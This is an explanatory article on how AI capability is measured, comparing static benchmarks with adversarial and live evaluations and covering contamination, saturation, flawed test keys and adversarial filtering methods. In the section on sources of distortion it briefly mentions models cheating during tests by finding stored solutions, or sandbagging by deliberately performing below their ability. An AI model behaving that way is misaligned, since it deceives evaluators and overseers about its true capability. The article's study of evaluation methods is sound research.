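# Adversarial and online evaluation of AI capability, compared with static benchmarks

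## What is a benchmark score meant to show, and what makes it mislead?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track their progress, developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators use them to judge what a system is fit for. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that every system gets the same tasks and scoring rule, and offline, meaning that the test is run away from real users. Anyone can repeat such a test cheaply and compare the results, but developers can also tailor their models to the test because its tasks don't change.

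Two other kinds of test try to avoid this. In an adversarial evaluation, testers choose questions, attacks or opponents in response to how a system behaves, to make it fail. In an online evaluation, new events, contests or real users supply the questions or the verdicts live, after the developer has stopped changing the system. "Online" here doesn't refer to an internet connection. How much either kind improves on a static benchmark depends on what goes wrong with static scores.

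### From score to capability

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand in for some phenomenon of interest. One of their examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored one. The system under test is a model plus whatever tools and prompts the evaluator gives it. Its capability is what it can do when it tries and has a fair chance. Its score is the result of one particular test, so it is only evidence of capability, as an exam mark is only evidence that a student knows chemistry. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous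 with capabilities.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's makers say it measures. Bean and 28 other expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on a benchmark that reuses those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. NIST, the US standards institute, has worked on estimating "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy beyond the particular questions in a benchmark. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to NIST, this may differ from accuracy on the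 benchmark itself.

Even people who build benchmarks disagree about how much a score shows beyond the test itself. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that makes and runs benchmarks, argues that a model which does well on a set of self-contained graduate science questions can answer other questions of that sort, and that nobody should have read more into the result. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable, and would have predicted much larger economic effects than followed if told in 2020 that models would reach 50% on such questions.

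METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and that had passed its automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR does not treat this as a hard limit on capability, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. But someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that the agent fixes 60% of bugs will overestimate it.

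### Where the distortion comes from

A benchmark score can differ from a model's actual capability because of what the developer did before the test, what the model does during it, or faults in the test.

The best-known problem on the developer's side is contamination, where test questions or answers, or close copies of them, turn up in a model's training data. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train on vast amounts of public text and code, and a benchmark that draws on public material or is posted on the web easily ends up in that data. Tuning to a test is harder to spot. The developer may never train on the questions, but chooses training data, prompts or model versions because they raise that particular score. Burnham points out that a laboratory might buy a training environment that happens to resemble a hidden benchmark.

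The effect of contamination on a score is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 100 questions and has memorised 30 of them. Memory supplies 30 correct answers. The other 60 came from the 70 questions that the model had to solve, so its success rate on those was 60/70, or about 86%. In general, with a score *s* and a memorised share *m*, the success rate on the rest is

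*u* = (*s* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

This assumes that the model gets every memorised question right. Interpreting *u* as the score the model would have got without memorisation also assumes that the memorised questions were no easier or harder than the others.

The inflation is only four points because the model was already good. A model that could solve 40% of unseen questions would score 58% with the same 30 memorised, a gain of 18 points. Near the top of a ranking, though, even four points can reverse the order of two models. A rival that had memorised nothing and solved 88% of the questions would rank below the model with 90%, despite being better at solving unseen questions.

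*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the questions most similar to the training data and performance on those least similar. Part of the gap may arise because common kinds of problem are also easier, so memorisation may not explain all of it.

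The model can distort the result during the test by cheating, for instance by finding the stored solution, or by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

Faults in the test include wrong answer keys, vague questions and scoring programs that reject correct work. The harness, which is the software that presents the tasks, supplies the tools and records the score, can also be at fault. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI overhauled its harness, computing environments and usage limits for the benchmark in February 2026 and reran key models. The same models scored significantly higher. Evaluators call the effort to get a system's best performance "elicitation", and a low score may only mean that they did too little of it.

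### How a benchmark ages: GPQA

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, had an unusually long useful life. David Rein and colleagues built it at the end of 2023 from 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its early results. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and had full web access. The hardest part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

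Burnham dates GPQA's real saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years later. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Many benchmarks at the time lasted only months, and Burnham credits GPQA's longer life to expensive checking by several experts per question. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treated GPQA as the typical example of an obsolete kind of benchmark, made of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that an expert human can answer within hours. Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. The top score in the September 1, 2026 table on its *GPQA Diamond* page is 95.45%. The test has only 198 questions, so an ordinary calculation of sampling error can't reliably distinguish that score from any of the next 23. Another independent tester,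 Artificial Analysis, reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a difference of one or two questions.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give saturation a measurable definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnated when the top models cluster well below that ceiling, since a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

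Their index takes the gap between the best score and the fifth-best and divides it by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. Call the result *R*. The index is then

*S* = exp(−*R*²),

which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks into the noise. They count anything from 0.7 upwards as high saturation and anything from 0.9 as very high. So that huge test sets do not dominate the results, they calculate the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions.

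On GPQA Diamond, the first and fifth models in the Vals AI table are 1.5 points apart. With the square-root rule, the standard error is about 8.4 points, so *R* is about 0.18 and *S* about 0.97, which is very high saturation. Counting all 198 questions lowers the standard error to about 2.3 points and *S* to about 0.64, which is moderate saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, their ranking of benchmarks changed little (correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking therefore depends less on this choice than any count of saturated benchmarks does.

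Of the 60 benchmarks, all text-based and widely used, 29 had saturated, including 14 in the very high band. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This age trend is not statistically significant on its own, but when all the factors were analyzed together, age and test-set size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size should be read with some caution, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, so the formula gives it a lower index for the same gap in scores. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. Using free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference, and neither did keeping the questions private, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

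The researchers suspect that age matters because models are repeatedly optimised against an unchanging target, but they say their data cannot establish the cause. A simpler process would produce the same pattern, because older benchmarks have had more years of improving models tested on them. Saturation can also be good news, since if the test was valid, many models scoring near the maximum means that they have learnt to do the task.

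### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had problems with both the test itself and the training data. In each task, a model receives a bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source software projects, along with the code from before the fix, and must repair it. The model succeeds if its code passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500.

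On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required some detail that the task never mentioned. The tests for one task, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

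Those percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model had already failed. The faulty tasks, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, make up 16% of the whole. But as models improve, they solve the sound tasks, so impossible ones make up a growing share of the tasks that remain unsolved.

OpenAI also alleged contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes that they could hardly have known without seeing them in training. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could recite a task's wording and the exact fix when given little more than the task's identification number. This shows that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but not how many points the exposure added to their scores.

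Later scores make the case harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a striking leap on many benchmarks. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, gives its score on SWE-bench Verified as 93.9%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. If 82 of the 500 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 84%, so Claude Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 or so of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had faulted. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the unstated requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, and the score alone can't show which. Anthropic argued against memory as the explanation. According to *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on the system card, the company had another Claude model estimate the probability that each repair came from memory, discounting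 any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.

### Two questions that sort the alternatives

Tests address these problems in different ways, and it is enough to classify them by whether the challenge responds to the system and whether somebody produces or judges the test live.

| | Tasks and scoring fixed beforehand | Tasks or verdicts produced live |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenge stays the same however the system behaves** | GPQA: one set of science questions for every model | LiveCodeBench: fresh problems from programming contests |
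| **Challenge responds to a system's behaviour** | A Dynabench question set: people write questions to make a model fail, then keep them for later models | OpenAI's contamination probe: GPT-5 changes its prompts after each reply |

According to Artificial Analysis, LiveCodeBench continually collects new problems from competitive-programming sites. A problem counts as live only for models finished before it appeared. The judging can be live instead. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges marked Google's anonymous solutions alongside those of the human contestants.

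Akhtar and colleagues mention Dynabench as an example of adversarial data collection. Dynabench includes questions based on the failures of an adversary model, which is often not the model tested later. OpenAI's probe does respond to the system being tested, but it measures memory of a benchmark rather than programming skill.

Live questions are meant mainly to counter contamination, since nobody can train on a problem that does not exist yet. Adversarial questions are meant mainly to counter saturation, since testers keep looking for whatever models still get wrong. But a hard test can still be invalid. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. The best models passed 23.3% of them at first and 80.3% eight months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30%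 of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some hidden tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath consists of original problems written by professional mathematicians, which typically take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

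## How are test questions built to defeat a model?

A tester who wants questions a model gets wrong can discard the ones it gets right, pay people to write new ones it fails, or have another model search for its weaknesses. Someone also has to check the questions, because an error in the stored answer can make a correct response look like a failure.

Researchers first took up these methods because models were scoring well for the wrong reasons. In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, a system reads a passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The people who wrote hypotheses for older test sets often put words such as "not" and "never" into the false ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple word-counting program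 on the hypotheses of one such set, MNLI. It got 54.3% right without seeing the passages, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Filtering a pool of candidates

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to remove such giveaways automatically. Each SWAG question describes a moment in a video and offers four endings. One is the real caption of what happened next, and the other three come from 1,023 candidates that a language model wrote for that scene.

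To choose the wrong endings, the researchers split the questions at random, trained simple classifiers on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested the classifiers on the other 20%. They replaced generated endings that the classifiers easily identified with ones that the classifiers labeled as real, then split the questions again and repeated the process. The classifiers used only style, such as an ending's length and word choice, and their accuracy fell over the rounds from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, then removed gibberish. People got 88% of the finished questions right, and the best models of the time got less than 60%.

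Google's language model BERT soon scored above 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on SWAG's endings without the scenes, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. BERT had mostly learnt to recognise the style of machine-written text, including patterns that SWAG's simpler classifiers had missed.

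When BERT was used to filter the old endings, its accuracy still settled at about 75%, because too few of the candidates could pass for human writing. When OpenAI's first GPT model generated the endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. So the researchers built a new test, HellaSwag, using GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them, and added how-to articles to the video captions. People got 95.6% right and BERT got 47.3%. An older model that was not used in the filtering scored 33.3%, down from 59% on SWAG.

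The filtering took a lot of human checking. For the video captions, it at first left questions that people got right only 60% of the time, and raising that to 94% took several rounds of replacing endings. Even so, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) criticises HellaSwag for grammatical errors and nonsensical text. Such faults in the wrong endings can give away the right one.

SWAG's method works only where a machine writes the wrong answers, and it requires retraining the filtering model at every step. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a lighter version, AFLite, which removes whole questions from an existing pool. Its questions follow an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one problem from that test, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the system must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large"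 to "small" reverses the answer. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions, and 53,000 passed checks by other workers before the filtering.

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside. RoBERTa turned each of the other 47,000 or so into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. They trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 questions picked at random, and it predicted the answers to all the rest. They did this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
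3. They gave each question a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made for it.
4. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that those scores were at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the smaller pool until fewer than 500 questions reached 0.75.

In the first pass, each question is left out of the training selection about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers predict its answer correctly in 45 of those 50 cases, the question scores 0.9 and may be removed. After about 70 passes, 12,282 questions remained. The best model got 79.1% on them, and people got 94%.

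AFLite detected patterns that nobody had specified in advance. One problem it discarded contrasts a climber who can manage only beginner walls with one who climbs advanced walls, and asks which is "weak". A model can answer by matching the negative word to the negative description. A search for single telltale words would miss this pattern because it depends on the relationship between two parts of the sentence.

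*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to existing benchmarks. On SNLI, another inference test, filtering cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000 and RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Randomly cutting the training data to the same size lowered accuracy by only about four points, so the loss of data explains little of the drop. A single filtering pass with one model left RoBERTa at 72.1%, so repeating the filtering also mattered.

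But human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite can't distinguish questions that contain a giveaway from those that are merely easy, so it removes both. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, also found that the ranking of models can change depending on which model is used for filtering. AFLite needs a huge pool of questions as well. It removed about three-quarters of the questions it filtered for WinoGrande, and a set the size of GPQA, with 448 questions, would be too small even to train the classifiers.

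### People writing against a live model

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues had crowd workers write new hypotheses, which a model answered immediately. One worker received a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker had to write a sentence that was definitely correct given the passage but that the model would misjudge, and wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered that the passage left this open. The worker suspected that the word "believed" had made the sentence look uncertain.

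If the model had answered correctly, the writer would have seen the probability it gave to each label and tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. Since the model failed, two other people judged the sentence for themselves. Both agreed that it followed from the passage, so the example counted. When the two checkers disagree, a third decides. That happened with the claim that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. One checker thought the passage left the matter open, but the other two called the claim false, as the writer had intended.

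The researchers ran three rounds. After each round, they trained a new model on the examples collected so far, and the next group of writers had to fool that model.

| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa models, trained partly on round 1 | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
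| 3 | RoBERTa models, trained partly on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to articles | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

From the second round on, each attempt went to a model picked at random from a group, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The small rise in errors in round 3 comes from its more varied passages. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate fell further, to 6.9%.

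In rounds 2 and 3, the checkers failed to confirm about half of the apparent errors. The writers earned a bonus for each confirmed failure, so they had a reason to make the model disagree with them, and an ambiguous sentence is an easy way to do that.

The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so the BERT model from round 1 scores 0% on that round's test. RoBERTa, which the writers were not trying to fool in round 1, was trained on the same older data as BERT. It scored 47.6% on the round 1 test, compared with about 91% on MNLI, so the writers had found weaknesses that the two models shared.

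There is good evidence that this method removes many of the giveaways in the hypotheses. The word-counting program that got 54.3% on MNLI gets 42% to 43% on Adversarial NLI, which is closer to the 33% expected from guessing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted every noun from the questions and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. A system reduced to guessing would keep 0%. Systems that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. This comparison isn't perfect, because the passages in the two benchmarks also differ. But the researchers also had two other language models write new questions, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without its usual cues. With the nouns deleted, all eight language models tested kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style questions.

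Building these questions mainly requires human time. Each confirmed failure took nearly five minutes of writing on average, in addition to the checkers' work. The time needed grows as models improve, because writers need more tries.

Later models have done better on Adversarial NLI without mastering it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that even the largest Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models scored at most 70% on round 3, while the best scores on some other inference tests had reached 80% to 90%. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that the original RoBERTa model averaged 56.1% over the three rounds, GPT-4o 71.4% and Qwen3.8-27B 75.2%. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, got 77.9% on a smaller sample. None of these was among the strongest models by then, so the scores don't show how hard the test still is for the leading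 systems.

### Letting a model do the searching

Language models can now take over writing the questions and much of the checking. In *VAULT* (2025), for example, one model writes the adversarial hypotheses and three others check them.

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, let a model choose the topics as well. They treat building a benchmark as a search for the topic with the highest score on an explicit formula. Let *v* be the list of accuracies that a group of models achieves on questions about one topic. Then

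difficulty = 1 − max(*v*)

separability = mean(|*v* − mean(*v*)|)

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between *v* and the accuracies predicted from older benchmarks

total = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is how spread out the models' scores are, measured by their average distance from the mean. Novelty is high when the models' ranking is hard to predict from older benchmarks. Separability is usually a small number, so the factor of 10 puts it on a similar scale to the other two.

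Suppose three models get 80%, 60% and 40% on a topic, in exactly the order older benchmarks predict. Difficulty is 0.2, separability is about 0.13 and novelty is 0, for a total of about 1.53. If the older benchmarks did not predict the order at all, the correlation would be 0, novelty would be 1 and the total would rise to 2.53.

The search starts with a broad subject such as history. GPT-4 proposes five topics, and the program drops any whose Wikipedia article has had fewer than 500,000 views, to avoid trivia. GPT-4 then writes about 50 questions on each topic from its article, and another model answers them without seeing the article. GPT-4 uses the results to propose harder topics. After eight rounds, the program scores every topic with the full formula, and GPT-4 writes a larger test on the best-scoring one. A run costs about $15.

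The best model got 44.0% of the resulting history questions wrong, compared with 10.3% on existing tests written by people. When the researchers left out the feedback between rounds, the figure fell to 25.7%, so much of the increase came from responding to the model's results. The search also found weaknesses that broad averages hide. Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on average in existing economics tests, came sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

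AutoBencher removes the advantage of a model that does well because benchmarks keep covering the same familiar topics. It doesn't look for giveaway wording. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of its questions and answers, which is at the upper end of the usual range for sets made by people. Some of the difficulty also comes from denying the tested models a tool. In mathematics, GPT-4 computes the answers by running Python code, while the other models must answer without it, so a low score may reflect weak arithmetic more than weak mathematics.

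AutoBencher searches for topics that are hard for models in general. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) fits the questions to one model's mistakes. The model first takes an ordinary multiple-choice test. A second model, the evaluator, reads a sample of the tested model's right and wrong answers, along with its reasoning, and writes a profile of its likely weaknesses. On a legal test, for instance, GPT-4o wrote that GPT-4o-mini mishandled similar-looking clauses with different wording, and long clauses with several exceptions. The evaluator then writes a new question to probe the suspected weakness, and revises the profile using feedback.

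A third model, acting as judge, rejects 40% to 70% of draft questions, for example because they are incorrect or too easy. An automatic comparison removes another 20% to 50% for being too similar to existing questions. Without this comparison, the evaluator could inflate the number of weaknesses it appears to find by rewording one successful question many times.

The model can't have memorised the questions, since the evaluator writes them after seeing its earlier answers. The drawback is that the results depend on the judge. The researchers asked 20 people to check 20 questions based on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the majority agreed with the judge on every question. However, any two people agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average, and the check provides little evidence about the judge's reliability on the legal questions, which need expert knowledge. Scores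 are also hard to compare between models when each has taken a different test.

*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses agents to turn a written specification into runnable software-engineering tasks, at an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes per task. The system does not look for tasks that a model fails. Bouzenia and Pradel warn that somebody must still check whether a task that runs is also valid.

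### Why a published set is static again

The makers of a question set can adapt it to defeat a model only while they are still building it. Once they publish it, every later model gets the same questions, chosen to defeat an adversary model that may be years out of date. The questions can become easier as soon as a larger version of the same model is tested. When Zellers and colleagues filtered HellaSwag's how-to questions with a smaller version of BERT, the full-size version, with three times as many parameters, scored 63%. It scored about 41% when they used the full-size version for the filtering.

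Publishing a test also lets developers train for it. Adversarial NLI came with about 163,000 training examples, and RoBERTa's score on the first round rose from 47.6% to 73.8% after it was trained on these and a set of fact-checking claims. On WinoGrande, the best score rose from 79.1% in 2019 to 91.2% by 2022, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The answers to WinoGrande's final test were kept private, so researchers reported results on the 1,267 validation questions, whose answers are public, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

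Leakage of the questions themselves is harder to establish. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models and found more than 70% of the passages from the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, but very few of the hypotheses. Most of that overlap is Wikipedia text, which the models would have been trained on even if the benchmark had never existed.

HellaSwag anticipates that models will eventually solve it, and proposes building a new set in the same format using the best models available at that time. Dynabench later provided a standing platform for this kind of renewal.

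## Do questions chosen because a model failed them measure capability?

Renewing an adversarial benchmark is worthwhile only if a model's failures make good test questions. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that they often don't. They accept that the usual language benchmarks had stopped working. The organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests from 2019, had to leave out most of the submitted tasks because BERT already matched a majority vote of crowd workers on them. But Bowman and Dahl think that choosing questions a model failed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark.

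### What the selection leaves out

A test of reading comprehension should cover all the skills that reading requires. Suppose the adversary model handles negation well but often miscounts. A test built from its failures will contain many counting questions and hardly any about negation, so a later model that can't handle negation will lose almost no points for it.

Bowman and Dahl also object to the incentives such a test creates. A new model can beat the adversary by making fewer mistakes or just different ones, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose its new mistakes. A developer could even produce different mistakes on purpose by avoiding the adversary's training data.

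Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, and someone builds a new test from the 200 that A failed. A scores 0% on it. B's score depends only on how many of those 200 it also failed. The table also includes a better model, C, and a worse one, D.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Failures shared with A | Score on A's 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B, if its errors are independent of A's | 80% | 40 | 80% |
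| B, if half its errors are also A's | 80% | 100 | 50% |
| C, if all its errors are also A's | 90% | 100 | 50% |
| D, if its errors are independent of A's | 70% | 60 | 70% |

Models A and B are equally good, but B wins easily because the tester chose questions that A had failed. If the tester had used B's failures instead, A would have won. Model D beats model C by 20 points on the new test, although D fails three times as many of the original questions.

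B's score on the full set is a weighted average:

full score = 0.2 × (score on A's failures) + 0.8 × (score on A's successes).

When half of the errors overlap, B correctly answers 50% of the questions A failed and 87.5% of the questions A got right, which gives 80% overall. The new test measures only B's accuracy on the questions A failed. A tester could estimate its accuracy on the others by keeping a random sample of them, but many would be easy for every model.

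### How to read a low score

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns against treating scores on these tests as measures of ability. Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean making AI systems sound less capable than they are. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%. Very similar models will also do badly on that test, however capable they are. These scores don't measure how often the models make mistakes on ordinary questions.

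The same selection would also lower a person's score. Many language questions have no answer that everyone accepts, so even a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority. If that happens on five questions out of 100, the reader scores 0% on a test made of those five. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This argument leaves open whether such tests can rank models, which the example of A and B gives reason to doubt. AFLite, the automatic filter used to build WinoGrande, relies on weak classifiers, so it doesn't force any model down to 0%, but it can still lower scores by an arbitrary amount.

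Bowman found several papers that cited results from Adversarial NLI without mentioning that its writers had tried to fool a model. One cited them as evidence that language models ignore negation.

Researchers also attribute old models' failures to new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting text to reading passages from SQuAD, a popular comprehension test. On a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the correct answer, the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, XLNet scored 69 on the altered passages, but researchers were still citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

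### The case for testing on failures

Bowman accepts that adversarial tests can help researchers find the limits of models and their training data. Bowman and Dahl also quote the website of Dynabench, a platform for collecting questions that fool a model. Its makers say that ordinary benchmarks saturate, contain giveaways, can be misleading, and lead researchers to overfit, which means tuning a system so closely to a test that it does worse elsewhere.

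The argument from saturation is partly statistical, because detecting the same proportional drop in errors takes more questions when scores are high. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, as does one from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand questions are enough to detect the first. Bowman and Dahl say the second takes about a hundred times as many, though a simple sampling calculation gives a factor of about twelve. They propose building ordinary benchmarks that are larger, harder and better checked, but estimate that 500,000 fairly simple questions, each labelled by ten people, would cost more than $1 million. Choosing questions that a model failed makes a small test difficult for much less money.

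Questions that one model failed can also expose weaknesses that other models share. RoBERTa, for example, did badly on the Adversarial NLI questions that people had written to fool BERT. Testers can therefore judge whether a set of failures is useful by trying the questions on models that played no part in choosing them. If those models also do badly, the weakness is probably common, provided the answer key is correct.

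### Why wrong answers pile up

Choosing questions that a model failed also selects for errors in the answer key. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, and a model errs on 3% of the other 980, or about 29. If it answers the 20 faulty questions correctly, the scoring program marks those wrong too. The model then appears to fail about 49 questions, and about 40% of them are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the original set.

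In general, if a share *e* of the stored answers is wrong and the model errs on a share *f* of the sound questions, the mislabelled share after filtering is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*).

The better the adversary model, the larger the share of mislabelled questions among those it fails. With the same 20 faulty questions, if the model errs on 20% of the sound ones, about 9% of the questions it fails are mislabelled. If it errs on only 1%, about 67% are. OpenAI found the same effect when it reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had failed.

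Because the answer key is faulty, a perfect model would score only about 60% on the 49 questions in the example, which is lower than a model that had memorised the key would score.

Errors are easier to find after filtering, because reviewers have to check only 49 questions instead of 1,000. If they catch and remove 18 of the 20 faulty ones, the mislabelled share falls to about 6%. That's why the checkers in Adversarial NLI mattered so much. Checking works less well when the questions have no agreed answer, or when few people know enough to judge them.

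### What happened with 18 adversary models

Phang and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the choice of adversary. They used 18 language models and four existing question sets: MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each model in turn as the adversary for AFLite, then scored all 18 models on the questions that remained. They adapted AFLite to train its classifiers only on separate training questions, and they averaged the results over repeated runs.

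Most of the models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test. When one of the strongest, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, served as the adversary, no model scored above 45% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives about 33%. In general, stronger adversaries left harder questions.

The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. The filter may be unfair to particular models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and a few lucky answers decide the order. The results on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA give some support to the second explanation. Most models stayed far above chance on those tests, and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, although the order wasn't fully stable.

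Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used to filter the questions, and none rose. Luck doesn't explain this, because if the order had become random, some of the lower-ranked models should have moved up. A fall of several places can still be a small drop in score, since the seven best models on the full MNLI test were within two points of each other.

Phang and colleagues also looked at how much people agreed on the answers. Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and a question was accepted only if at least three agreed. People agreed less on the questions that survived filtering with a stronger adversary, while the questions AFLite removed in its first pass had high agreement. The researchers couldn't tell whether the disputed questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more human answers to such questions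 and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide, instead of scoring it against the majority.

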